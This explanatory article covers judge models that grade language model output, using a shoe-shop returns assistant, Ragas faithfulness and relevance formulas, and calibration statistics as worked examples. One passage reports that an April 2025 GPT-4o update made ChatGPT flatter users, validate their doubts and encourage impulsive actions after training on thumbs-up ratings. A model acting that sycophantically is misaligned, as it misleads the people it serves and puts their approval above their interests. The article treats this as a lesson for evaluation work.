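# Judge models for measuring the hard-to-measure qualities of language model output

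## What a judge model is and what it is asked to grade

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Developers use judges for qualities that a simple program cannot check and that people are too slow to check at scale, such as whether an answer sticks to its source documents. Other names are LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), autograder and model-graded evaluation.

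### An error that simple checks miss

Suppose an online shoe shop uses a language model as its support assistant. The shop's software gives the model each customer's question along with the returns policy, which allows returns of unworn items within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots. The assistant replies, "You can return unworn items within 60 days of delivery for a full refund." The reply is fluent and polite, but the deadline is wrong, and a customer who trusts it may send her boots back on day 45 and get no refund.

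A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for this kind of mistake after its chatbot misstated the refund rules for bereavement fares. A passenger named Moffatt had claimed the 880 Canadian dollars he thought the airline owed him, and the airline had argued, CBS News reported, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". By mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for invented answers that sound like policy.

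Suppose the shop wants its automated tests to catch the 60-day answer. Staff have written a reference answer: "You can return unworn items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund."

The crudest test is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. It rejects the 60-day answer, but it would also reject "You have 30 days, as long as you haven't worn them", so a rejection is little evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), people labelled 1,200 answers from four models and judged 961 of them correct. Exact match accepted only 22% of the correct answers and one of the 239 wrong ones, so nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers.

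Word-overlap scores are more lenient, but here they give a wrong reply a high score. BLEU, which Papineni (2002) describes as a weighted average of phrase matches, compares a machine translation with human translations. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar scores for summaries, which count the words and word sequences that a summary shares with human-written ones. In the assistant's reply, 13 of the 14 words match the reference. ROUGE-L, the variant that looks for the longest run of words appearing in both texts in the same order (gaps allowed), gives it 13/14, or 0.93. BLEU, with phrases of one to four words, gives it about 0.78. ROUGE-L gives only 4/14, or 0.29, to a correct reply in different words: "Yes. Send them back unworn by day 30 after delivery and we refund everything."

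That ordering is backwards, and published evaluations can make the same mistake. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the common practice of treating any answer that scores below 0.3 on ROUGE-L as a hallucination, meaning an invented or false answer. Under that rule, the shop's correct reply fails and the 60-day reply passes. The paper gives a similar example, in which "23 episodes" scores well against a reference of "24 episodes". It also graded one set of answers from a small Mistral model with both ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o mini. ROUGE-L passed 7.8% of the answers, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. When people checked 200 of the Mistral model's answers, 40% of those that ROUGE-L had marked as errors really were errors, compared with 74% for the judge. The researchers picked those 200 from cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary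 answers.

Format checks do no better. The 60-day reply is short, contains no forbidden words and could carry a working link to the policy page.

A programmer could write a rule that fails any reply containing "60 days". This works for a known question and costs almost nothing. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, scores answers in roughly this way, using lists of expected and forbidden values, and cautions that the result does not fully assess every statement in a response. Someone has to think of each wrong value beforehand, so the rule would miss an error nobody anticipated, such as a promise to collect the boots from the customer's door.

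A person who has read the policy spots the error in seconds, but there are many answers to check. If the shop has 200 test questions and changes the prompt, the model or the documents ten times in a week, someone has to read 2,000 answers, which takes about 33 hours at a minute each.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

A judge gets a prompt containing the question, the answer, any source text that the assistant had, and a rubric that lists the criteria and their score levels or pass conditions. It returns a verdict (pass or fail, a score, or a preference) and usually an explanation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt and ŷ is the verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also includes feedback on how to improve the answer as a possible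 output.

For the shoe shop, the rubric might be a single rule that an answer fails if it states anything about returns that the policy does not support. The judge compares "60 days" with "30 days" and returns "fail", with a sentence naming the mismatch. The judge doesn't need a list of wrong numbers, and the same rubric also covers the promise of a doorstep collection.

Judges used in practice can be much more elaborate. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), judges graded essays from the Thai bar examination. Each judge received the question, the official model answer, the candidate's essay and the grading regulation that human examiners apply. It had to return a tier from 1 to 8, a score from 0 to 10 within that tier's range, and a paragraph of justification. The instructions stayed the same across 150 essays, and only the question, model answer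 and essay changed.

A judge of this kind can use only what is in its prompt and what it learned in training. If the shop changed its policy last week and the prompt contains the old one, the judge will grade by the old one. It also can't check whether an action took place. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an assistant that reports a flight as booked. What matters is whether the reservation exists in the database, which a program can check directly. A survey by You and colleagues covers a newer kind of judge that gathers evidence before deciding, by running code, opening files or searching for documents.

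### Grading one answer, comparing two, and using a reference

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

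Comparison suits small differences, such as which of two decent summaries reads better. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates, because comparing every pair takes 10 comparisons per question for 5 systems and 190 for 20. Comparison also doesn't show the shop whether a reply is fit to send. If one reply promises 60 days and another promises 90, a judge may well prefer the first, even though neither is fit to send. Pointwise grading can give both a failing grade. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pointwise grading can miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than preferences do when a team swaps the judge for another model.

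Li and colleagues warn against relying on scores to work out pairwise comparisons, or the reverse. A judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then choose B when it compares the two directly. It may also choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

Either form can include a reference answer, an example of what a good reply contains. This helps most where the judge's knowledge of the facts is unreliable. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but the reason for the improvement still holds. Comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than working out the solution.

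A reference answer is the reply the assistant should have given. Writing one takes effort, and most live questions have none. In reference-free grading, the judge relies on the rubric and, if there is one, the source text the assistant had to work from.

Researchers, including Zheng's group, were already using strong chat models as graders in early 2023. That June, Zheng and colleagues named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic comparison of its verdicts with human preferences. They wanted to evaluate chatbots on open-ended requests for which no reference answer could exist, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Later that year, *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches documents and then has a model answer from them. The shoe shop's assistant resembles such a system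 but is simpler.

### Faithful, correct, relevant

"Is this a good answer?" bundles together several questions that can have different answers. Three of them matter for almost any assistant that works from documents:

- Faithfulness is the degree to which the source text supports the claims in the answer, whether or not that text is true.
- Correctness is the degree to which those claims are true.
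- Answer relevance is the degree to which the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true.

To see how they can differ, suppose that the policy page in the assistant's prompt is a year old. It gives a 30-day limit and free return postage. The shop still has the same limit but now charges $5 for postage. The customer asks, "How long do I have to return these boots?"

| Answer | Faithful | Correct | Relevant |
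|---|---|---|---|
| "Return postage is free." | yes | no | no |
| "Return postage costs $5." | no | yes | no |
| "You have 60 days." | no | no | yes |
| "You have 30 days." | yes | yes | yes |

A judge that grades only one of these qualities will pass answers that fail the other two, so a team that measures only relevance would accept the 60-day reply.

The second row matters even though its claim is true. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which adapts a RAG system to Modern Greek, explains that retrieval is meant to stop a model from reciting facts from memory instead of using the documents. A remembered fact that is correct today will be wrong after the next policy change. The 2023 study of 1,200 answers has a milder case. Asked where the band One Direction is from, GPT-3.5 gave the expected answer, London, and added Mullingar, which the researchers counted as true although the supplied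 passage did not mention it.

Published definitions differ at the edges. Benchmarks usually measure correctness as agreement with a reference answer, which brings in some relevance too, because a true remark about postage would not match a reference about the deadline. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* also counts a misread passage as "faithful but wrong". Under the definition above, a misreading is unfaithful, since the passage does not support what the model took from it. A faithful answer goes wrong when the source is wrong. It can also simply fall short, as *Orbit AI* notes, when it reports only part of what the question called for. Relevance has its own wrinkle: Es and colleagues ignore factual accuracy in scoring it but mark down incomplete and padded answers. (Their formulas for faithfulness and relevance come later, with the scoring methods.)

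Many other qualities need judgment. Anthropic sketches a test in which an assistant handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The judge's rubric covers whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks the rest, such as whether the refund went through and was no more than $100. A tutoring company might want to know whether a hint teaches the next step or gives the solution away. Safety teams use judges to look for harmful compliance, where a model helps with a request it should have refused, and for refusals of harmless requests.

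### How often the judge is right

A judge is a model and makes mistakes, so its verdicts need checking against people's. The material for this is a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the shop's staff label 200 answers, 100 acceptable and 100 not, and the judge then grades the same 200. (The counts are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

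| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, here 90/100, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails, here 70/100, or 0.7. The people's labels determine which answers count as acceptable. This judge is better at recognising good answers than at catching bad ones, and it passes 30 of the bad ones. Later examples reuse this judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also illustrates its method with these two rates.

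Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing, combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, so its J is 0. A judge that tosses a coin also has a J of 0. Plain accuracy can hide this. If 95 of every 100 answers are acceptable, the judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. The mix of good and bad answers does not affect sensitivity or specificity, because each comes from a single column of the table.

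The 2023 study provides real data for the same calculation. Exact match had a sensitivity of 0.22 and a specificity above 0.99, for a J of about 0.22. GPT-4, grading the same answers with the reference in its prompt, had a sensitivity of about 0.89 and a specificity of about 0.87, for a J of 0.76. The questions were factual and had short reference answers, which makes grading easier for a judge.

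Some papers define sensitivity the other way round, as the share of bad outputs the judge catches. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) do this in *Balanced Accuracy* when the judge is looking for safety violations. Swapping the labels swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing all three figures, with confidence intervals, alongside any result that relies on a judge.

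Collot and colleagues also show what J means in practice. If a share x of the assistant's answers is truly acceptable, the example judge passes 0.9 of those and wrongly passes 0.3 of the rest:

measured pass rate = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x

The number multiplying x is J. If the shop improves its assistant so that the true share of acceptable answers rises from 50% to 60%, the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 66%, a gain six-tenths the size of the real one.

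## Why measure a quality that is expensive to measure

Staff had to label 200 answers just to learn how often the example judge is wrong. The shoe shop could reasonably decide to skip measuring faithfulness and track figures it can collect with almost no effort, such as reply length and customers' thumbs-up ratings.

### How an unmeasured quality slips

Skipping an expensive measurement is a problem because teams choose what to release using the numbers they have. They try a change and keep it if those numbers improve, but a change rarely affects only one quality. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to answer every question directly and stop sending customers to the policy page. Replies get shorter and ratings go up, but the assistant also starts guessing whenever the policy doesn't cover a case. If the shop tracks only length and ratings, it keeps the new prompt and tries a similar one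 the next week. Faithfulness can fall a little with each change without affecting either measurement.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it and began withdrawing it within days.

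The company then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems that it can't perfectly quantify, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions. The episode doesn't prove that a judge would have caught the problem. People noticed it first, but the company decided against them because the other side had quantitative evidence.

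### An older version of the argument

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to manage the Vietnam War through statistics, including counts of enemy dead. In a 1971 speech to a marketing audience, Daniel Yankelovich named the McNamara fallacy after him and described its four steps. People start by measuring whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Then they disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that it isn't important, and finally they say that it doesn't exist. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, a paper on mine clearance, quotes Yankelovich's description.

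In this account, an arbitrary number is no better than no number. A judge that nobody has compared with people produces arbitrary numbers, so the warning applies to using an unchecked judge as well as to having no judge.

Manheim (2023) explains in *Building less-flawed metrics* that teams are tempted to use data that relates superficially to a goal partly because it is easier to collect than the data they need. Nutrition researchers, for instance, can easily ask people what they ate, but the answers are inaccurate.

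Douglas Hubbard, whose book *How to Measure Anything* is about putting numbers on business intangibles, argues that a measurement need not be exact. He defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". In the extracts collected in *'How to Measure Anything' by Douglas W. Hubbard* (2015), he adds that reducing uncertainty can be worth much more than it costs. He also argues that anything people care about must be detectable in some way. The shop can detect unfaithful answers when boots arrive on day 45 with an angry note. By Hubbard's definition, a judge that often errs can still measure faithfulness if its verdicts reduce the shop's uncertainty.

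### What a mediocre judge can detect

Suppose a new prompt cuts the assistant's true faithfulness from 95% to 90%, which doubles the share of unfaithful answers. With the example judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, measured faithfulness would fall from 87% to 84%. The drop is still visible, but it is three points instead of five. Both measurements are too low, though a team can correct them if it knows the judge's error rates.

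A three-point gap could also be luck. The usual standard asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The number of answers this takes from each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the 5% and 80% thresholds.

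| | Old prompt | New prompt | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 95% | 90% | about 430 |
| Example judge | 87% | 84% | about 2,160 |

The judge needs five times as many answers. Most of the increase comes from the smaller gap, because multiplying the gap by 0.6 multiplies the number of answers needed by 1/0.6², or about 2.8. The rest comes from extra noise, since pass rates nearer to 50% vary more from sample to sample.

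Using the judge may still be worthwhile, even though it needs five times as many answers. People would have to read 860 answers for one comparison, which takes over 14 hours at a minute each, while the judge could grade its 4,320 unattended. But the shop has only 200 test questions. With one answer per question from each version, a comparison using the judge would detect this drop about 13% of the time, and one using perfect labels would detect it only 48% of the time. Running both prompts on the same questions usually makes a drop easier to detect, since a hard question tends to be hard for both, but the formula doesn't account for this. Large drops are much easier to detect. If the new prompt cut faithfulness from 95% to 60%, the judge would need only about 60 answers per version.

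This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both versions, which can be wrong. Suppose the new prompt makes the assistant quote a real policy clause beside each wrong claim, and the judge accepts more of these claims because of the quotation, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.4 on the new answers. The judge then passes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 87%, of the new answers, and the measured drop disappears.

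An even smaller change in the judge can cause the reverse error. Suppose faithfulness stays at 95%, but the judge rejects slightly more of the faithful answers in the new style, so its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The pass rate falls to 84%, as it would if the assistant had got worse. A small drop in sensitivity lowers the pass rate this much because nearly all the answers are faithful. A team that changes the style of its answers therefore has to recheck the judge on the new style before trusting a small difference in the pass rate.

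### What the result is worth

Hubbard and a co-author write in *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (Analytics, 2014) that "even imperfect information has a computable value for decisions". The shop can compute that value. Suppose it estimates a one-in-five chance that a new prompt causes the five-point drop, which would cost $10,000 in wrong refunds and complaints. Otherwise the prompt saves $3,000 of staff time (both sums are invented). Launching without a test has an expected gain of 0.8 × $3,000 − 0.2 × $10,000, or $400, so the shop would launch.

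With a test, the shop launches a prompt only if the judge's scores don't show that quality got worse. The test has a 5% false positive rate, and half of those errors are in the "got worse" direction, so it wrongly blocks a harmless prompt 2.5% of the time.

| Evidence before launch | Harmful prompts caught | Expected gain | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $400 | none |
| Judge, 200 answers per version | 13% | $600 | $200 |
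| Judge, 2,160 answers per version | 80% | $1,940 | $1,540 |
| Certain knowledge | 100% | $2,400 | $2,000 |

Even the weak test on 200 answers is worth $200 here, though that wouldn't pay for much labelling unless the shop used the judge repeatedly. The larger test is worth about three-quarters as much as certainty would be.

The test's value depends entirely on the decision. If a harmless prompt saved $100,000 instead of $3,000, launching would be the better choice even after an alarm, so the test would be worth nothing. *We've been thinking about measurement all wrong*, an essay on Hubbard's book, also concludes that measurement has value only to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about a decision.

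### Objections from people who build evaluations

The calculation depends on having a working judge. Hamel Husain, who advises companies on evaluating AI products, thinks many teams don't have one. Evaluation libraries offer ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and in *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025) he advises against relying on these scores. He writes that good scores on such metrics don't mean that a system works. He quotes Eleanor Berger, an instructor on his course, who says that at worst the metrics "create an illusion of confidence that is unjustified".

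Husain is right about any metric that nobody has checked. If its Youden's J is close to 0, its pass rate will stay flat even if the real quality collapses. A team that sees the flat line may stop looking for problems, which is worse than having no metric and knowing that it is guessing. Husain recommends reading outputs, finding the specific ways the product fails, building a pass-or-fail check for each important one and comparing each check with human labels. The shop's rule about unsupported claims on returns is that kind of check, unlike a general "hallucination score".

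In *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025), Husain says a judge requires more than 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and subject experts. *AI Evals*, a longer guide he wrote with Shreya Shankar, recommends 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure. Husain would build judges only for failures that persist after the team has fixed its prompts.

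*Case Study* (Husain, July 2026) describes wasted evaluation work on a lesson planner for Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit with about a million monthly users. In Husain's account, Lucas Machado Rocha, who was working on the planner, wrote a rubric before studying what went wrong. Most of the failures it covered never turned up, so his team labelled data it didn't need. The team also built an evaluation for plans that contained two learning goals instead of one, then stopped the problem by changing the prompt.

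Eugene Yan worries more about what happens once the judge is running. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, he argues that automated evaluators can't make up for a team that has stopped reading its system's outputs and its customers' complaints. A judge checks only for the failures in its rubric. If the assistant starts promising free laces with every pair, a judge that checks only claims about returns will pass the reply, and someone will have to find the error by reading it. OpenAI's testers caught something that no evaluation tested for. But Yan also says that teams can't improve outcomes they can't measure, and he wants people to keep sampling and labelling outputs so that the judge stays in line with their judgment.

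In product search, a judge can agree with people on most cases and still mislead. Search teams use judges to label how relevant a product is to a query, so they can tune the ranking without asking people to relabel everything. They collect some human labels, write a prompt that reproduces them and apply it to new queries. If the judge reaches 90% agreement, much of that may come from obvious cases that simple algorithms also get right. The other 10% can include products that look relevant but aren't, or the reverse, and a team that wants better search most needs good labels for those products. For example, American furniture shops sell bistro tables for outdoor use, but a judge that associates them with restaurants will mark them down in a search for outdoor seating.

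The 90% figure also applies only to the kinds of query that people labelled. When the furniture shop adds search by room, nobody knows how well the judge handles those queries until people label some of them. The judge may also lack information about what shoppers like to click on unless somebody supplies it. It can still flag a change that breaks search on the kinds of query where people have checked it, but many teams use it for more than that.

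### Starting with something rough

In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes teams that keep putting off building an evaluation because they think of it as a big investment, with 100 or 1,000 examples and carefully validated metrics. Meanwhile, people keep reading dozens of outputs after every update. He recommends starting with about five examples and a crude metric, accepting that the evaluation will be partial and noisy, and improving it alongside the product. A team with a refund assistant might first check only whether the assistant issued the refund correctly, and evaluate the wording of its message later.

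Ng also offers a test for evaluations. If a skilled person finds version A significantly better than version B, A should score significantly higher, and if the two perform about equally, their scores should be close. When the scores for a pair fail this test, the team should fix the evaluation.

Five examples can't pass that test when the versions are at all close in quality, because one changed verdict moves the score by 20 points. Even with perfect labels, an assistant that is faithful 95% of the time gets all five right in 77% of runs, and one that is faithful 90% of the time does so in 59%. In an earlier letter, *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Ng concedes that judges' scores are better than nothing but sometimes too noisy for him to tell whether a change helped. Five examples will catch a prompt that breaks the assistant outright, and the team can expand the set later.

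Measuring only part of the job also carries a risk, because the refund can go through correctly while the message wrongly promises 60 days. Ng allows partial measures as long as they correlate with overall performance, but the correlation can weaken once a team selects for the measure. In Manheim's example, height correlates with basketball skill, but among the very tallest players, the best few are unlikely to be the tallest. If the shop only ever checks refunds, it has stopped at Yankelovich's first step.

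Ng and Husain disagree less in practice than their numbers, five examples and 100, suggest. Husain and Shankar recommend starting without automation, by spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. Ng's five examples could come from that reading. The 100 labels are for a judge whose verdicts the team plans to rely on.

Husain and Yan disagree more sharply about when to write evaluations. Yan favours writing them before building a feature, the way some programmers write tests before code. Husain generally advises against this because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, though he makes an exception for firm rules such as never mentioning competitors. Nova Escola's unused criteria support Husain's view, but they come from only one project.

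### What each kind of check costs

A code check, an ordinary program that tests a condition exactly, is the cheapest option. Expert review is the most expensive per answer. A judge model costs little to run, but it needs expert labels before anyone can trust it.

| | To set up | To keep going | To check 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | a few passing and failing examples per condition | little | almost nothing |
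| Judge | a rubric and 100–200 expert labels per type of failure | weekly attention | about $10 |
| Expert review | an expert who knows the users | the expert's time | about 17 hours |

The set-up figures come from Husain and Shankar, and the 17 hours assume a minute per answer. The $10 comes from an example in Ng's earlier letter, which assumes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per query at $10 per million tokens, a price that is now out of date. At that rate, testing 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 examples each would cost $200, while people would need 333 hours to read the same 20,000 answers. Ng found the $200 striking because development on many of his projects had cost almost nothing until the evaluations began.

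This comparison overstates the judge's benefit, because its verdicts carry less information than an expert's. Checking the shop's 2,000 answers a week would take people 33 hours. For detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, however, 2,000 verdicts from the example judge are worth about 400 human labels, which people could produce in under seven hours. Labelling 200 answers to check the judge takes a little over three hours. On these figures, the judge saves more time in its first week than the check takes, but the weekly saving is nearer to seven hours than 33, before subtracting time for upkeep.

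A team can also make measurement cheaper by changing the product. Husain (2026) argues in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* that if a team struggles to check its product's output, its customers probably do too. He advised the founder of a tool that wrote medical reports of 50 pages or more for injury claims. To trust a report, a doctor had to go back through the whole chart. Husain suggested that the tool first extract the relevant facts, link each to its page in the chart and point out contradictions, so that the doctor could resolve them before the tool assembled the report. Evaluators then have smaller questions to answer, such as whether a linked page supports a claim. Similarly, the shoe shop could have its assistant quote the policy sentence behind each answer. Code could confirm that the sentence is in the policy, and the judge would then decide whether it supports the answer.

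### When to leave a quality unmeasured

Some problems need fixing but not measuring. If the assistant signs its replies with the wrong shop name, somebody should correct the prompt, as the Nova Escola team did to fix its extra learning goals. A judge is worth considering if the fault keeps coming back.

Other qualities need to be measured but don't require a judge. To test whether an assistant saved a new contact, Husain and Shankar would have a program check that the database contains exactly one matching record. This check needs no human labels and takes so few resources that the team can run it on every change, even if it always passes.

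A team should also delay measuring a quality when its own people can't agree on what counts as good. Nova Escola's two labellers agreed less often than chance would predict, so a judge would have had no consistent standard to learn from. The team rewrote its rubric with teaching experts and labelled the data again. Manheim warns that when people's goals truly conflict, an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing.

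Some judges produce scores that nobody would act on. Husain and Shankar would run a judge for a minor formatting preference only occasionally, or drop it. Once every test example passes, they would also retire an expensive judge of general answer quality, or run it every couple of weeks, because the team no longer learns anything new from it. But if a legal assistant might disclose confidential information, they would run the judge that checks for this before every release, even if it had never found a failure, and try to write harder test cases for it.

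## Scoring faithfulness and answer relevance

The shop's rubric so far has one question about a whole reply: does it state anything about returns that the policy doesn't support? Ragas, the 2023 method for RAG systems, applies that question to each statement separately and turns the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. It scores relevance less directly. Many later tools count supported statements as Ragas does, so its formulas help show what such scores measure.

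### Counting supported statements

Faithfulness scoring has three steps. First, a judge model gets the question and the answer and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements. It then gets the source text with the list of statements, and decides for each one whether it follows from the source. The prompt that Es and colleagues wrote for this step asks for a brief explanation before each yes or no. Finally, ordinary code does the division:

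F = supported statements / all statements

The *Faithfulness* page of the Ragas documentation gives an example in which the source describes Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. The answer makes two statements, that he was born in Germany and that he was born on 20 March 1879. The source supports only the first, so the faithfulness score F is 0.5.

In an example with a longer reply, a customer asks the shop's assistant, "How long do I have to return these boots?" The assistant answers, "Our returns policy covers all footwear. You have 60 days from delivery, and the boots must be unworn. We refund the card you paid with, within five working days."

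| Statement | Does the policy support it? |
|---|---|
| The returns policy covers footwear. | yes |
| The customer has 60 days from delivery. | no |
| The boots must be unworn. | yes |
| The refund goes to the card the customer paid with. | yes |
| The refund takes up to five working days. | yes |

F is 4/5, or 0.8, a respectable score for an answer that could lose the customer her refund. She asked only about the deadline, and that is the only statement she acts on. The formula gives it the same weight as each of the four harmless statements, so five more true statements would raise the score to 0.9 without helping her.

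An average over many replies also hides how errors are distributed. Suppose two assistants each write 200 replies. The first gets one of five statements wrong in every reply, so it misleads every customer. The second writes 160 flawless replies and invents everything in the other 40, so it misleads one customer in five. Both assistants have an average score of 0.8. A team should therefore also look at the share of replies with an F of exactly 1. Under the documentation's definition, a response is faithful only if the context supports all its claims, even though the score gives partial credit.

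Under the stricter rule, longer faithful replies are more likely to fail, because each statement is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported statements, independently of each other, a faithful reply with five statements passes only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and one with ten passes 60% of the time. The shop could instead list the kinds of statement that customers act on, such as deadlines, prices and conditions, and fail a reply only if one of those lacks support.

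### Guessing the question from the answer

To score answer relevance, Ragas works backwards. A model sees the answer without the question and writes n questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Code compares each generated question with the real one by cosine similarity, which for vectors a and b is

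sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The relevance score is the average over the n generated questions q₁ to qₙ, where q is the real question:

AR = [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)] / n

Suppose the assistant's whole reply is "You have 60 days from delivery to return the boots", and n is 3. (The similarities are invented.)

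| Generated question | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|
| How long do I have to return my boots? | 0.97 |
| What is the deadline for returning boots? | 0.92 |
| When does the return period start? | 0.75 |

The score is 2.64/3, or 0.88. A reply about free return postage would lead to questions about postage and score lower.

The 60-day reply scores 0.88 even though it is false, because the calculation doesn't use the policy. If the reply correctly said 30 days, the model would probably write the same three questions, and the score would be the same. This fits the definition of relevance, but it makes the score useless as a sign of quality without a faithfulness score. The score also has no natural pass mark, because another embedding model would give different similarities for the same questions.

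A third Ragas score, context relevance, is for the retrieved text. The model picks out the sentences that help answer the question, and the score is the fraction of sentences it picks. If the policy page has 20 sentences and the model picks two, context relevance is 0.1.

### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues tested the three scores in 2023 on WikiEval, a dataset they built for the test from 50 Wikipedia pages on events since the start of 2022. They had ChatGPT write a question about each page's introduction and answer it from that text. They then produced a worse alternative for each quality. For faithfulness, they had ChatGPT answer without seeing the page; for answer relevance, they told it to answer incompletely; and for context relevance, they added loosely related sentences to the passage.

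Two annotators picked the better item in each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% on answer relevance, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then counted how often the annotators' choice had the higher Ragas score, with gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge. For comparison, they had ChatGPT grade each item directly from 0 to 10, and broke ties at random.

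| | Ragas | 95% interval | Direct 0–10 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.95 | 0.85–0.98 | 0.72 | 0.58–0.83 |
| Answer relevance | 0.78 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.52 | 0.39–0.65 |
| Context relevance | 0.70 | 0.56–0.81 | 0.63 | 0.49–0.75 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The intervals, calculated here from the sample size, are wide because there were only 50 pairs. The leads on faithfulness and answer relevance are too large to be luck, but the seven-point lead on context relevance could easily be.

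The main weakness is that the faithfulness pairs were easy, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The events came after the model's reported training cutoff, so an answer written without the page was mostly guesswork and probably differed from the page in many places. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tried simple word-overlap scores on the same pairs. BLEU picked the more faithful answer 86% of the time and ROUGE-L 90%. ROUGE-L also gave the shop's 60-day reply 0.93, so a high result on WikiEval is little evidence that a method can catch one wrong number in an otherwise accurate reply.

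The same researchers reran Ragas with newer judges. With GPT-4o, Ragas picked the right answer 94% of the time, counting a tie as half. ARES, which grades the whole answer without splitting it, reached 96% with the same model. Much of the 23-point gap in 2023 therefore probably came from the older model being bad at grading whole answers. Splitting can still produce finer scores. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, TruLens, which also grades whole answers, gave both answers the same score in 31% of pairs, compared with 8% for Ragas.

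RAG-Zeval is a small judge, with 7 billion parameters, that splits the answer, quotes its evidence and gives its verdicts in one pass. Li, Li and colleagues trained it without human labels. They had a model write several answers to each question while varying how strongly it relied on the source, so they knew in advance which answers should rank higher. They rewarded the judge when its F scores reproduced that ranking. Training raised its WikiEval result from 93.0% to 99.2%. They also tested it on 280 pairs of answers that people had compared for correctness, using the correct answer in place of the source in the formula. Its scores correlated with people's preferences at 0.50, compared with 0.40 for ROUGE-L.

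### Where the formulas fail

F measures whether the source supports the reply, not whether the source is correct, so a reply that repeats an out-of-date policy page scores 1. If the retrieval software finds only half of the policy, a true statement about the other half counts as unsupported. That verdict is correct by the definition of faithfulness, but the fault is in the retrieval, so rewriting the assistant's prompt won't fix it.

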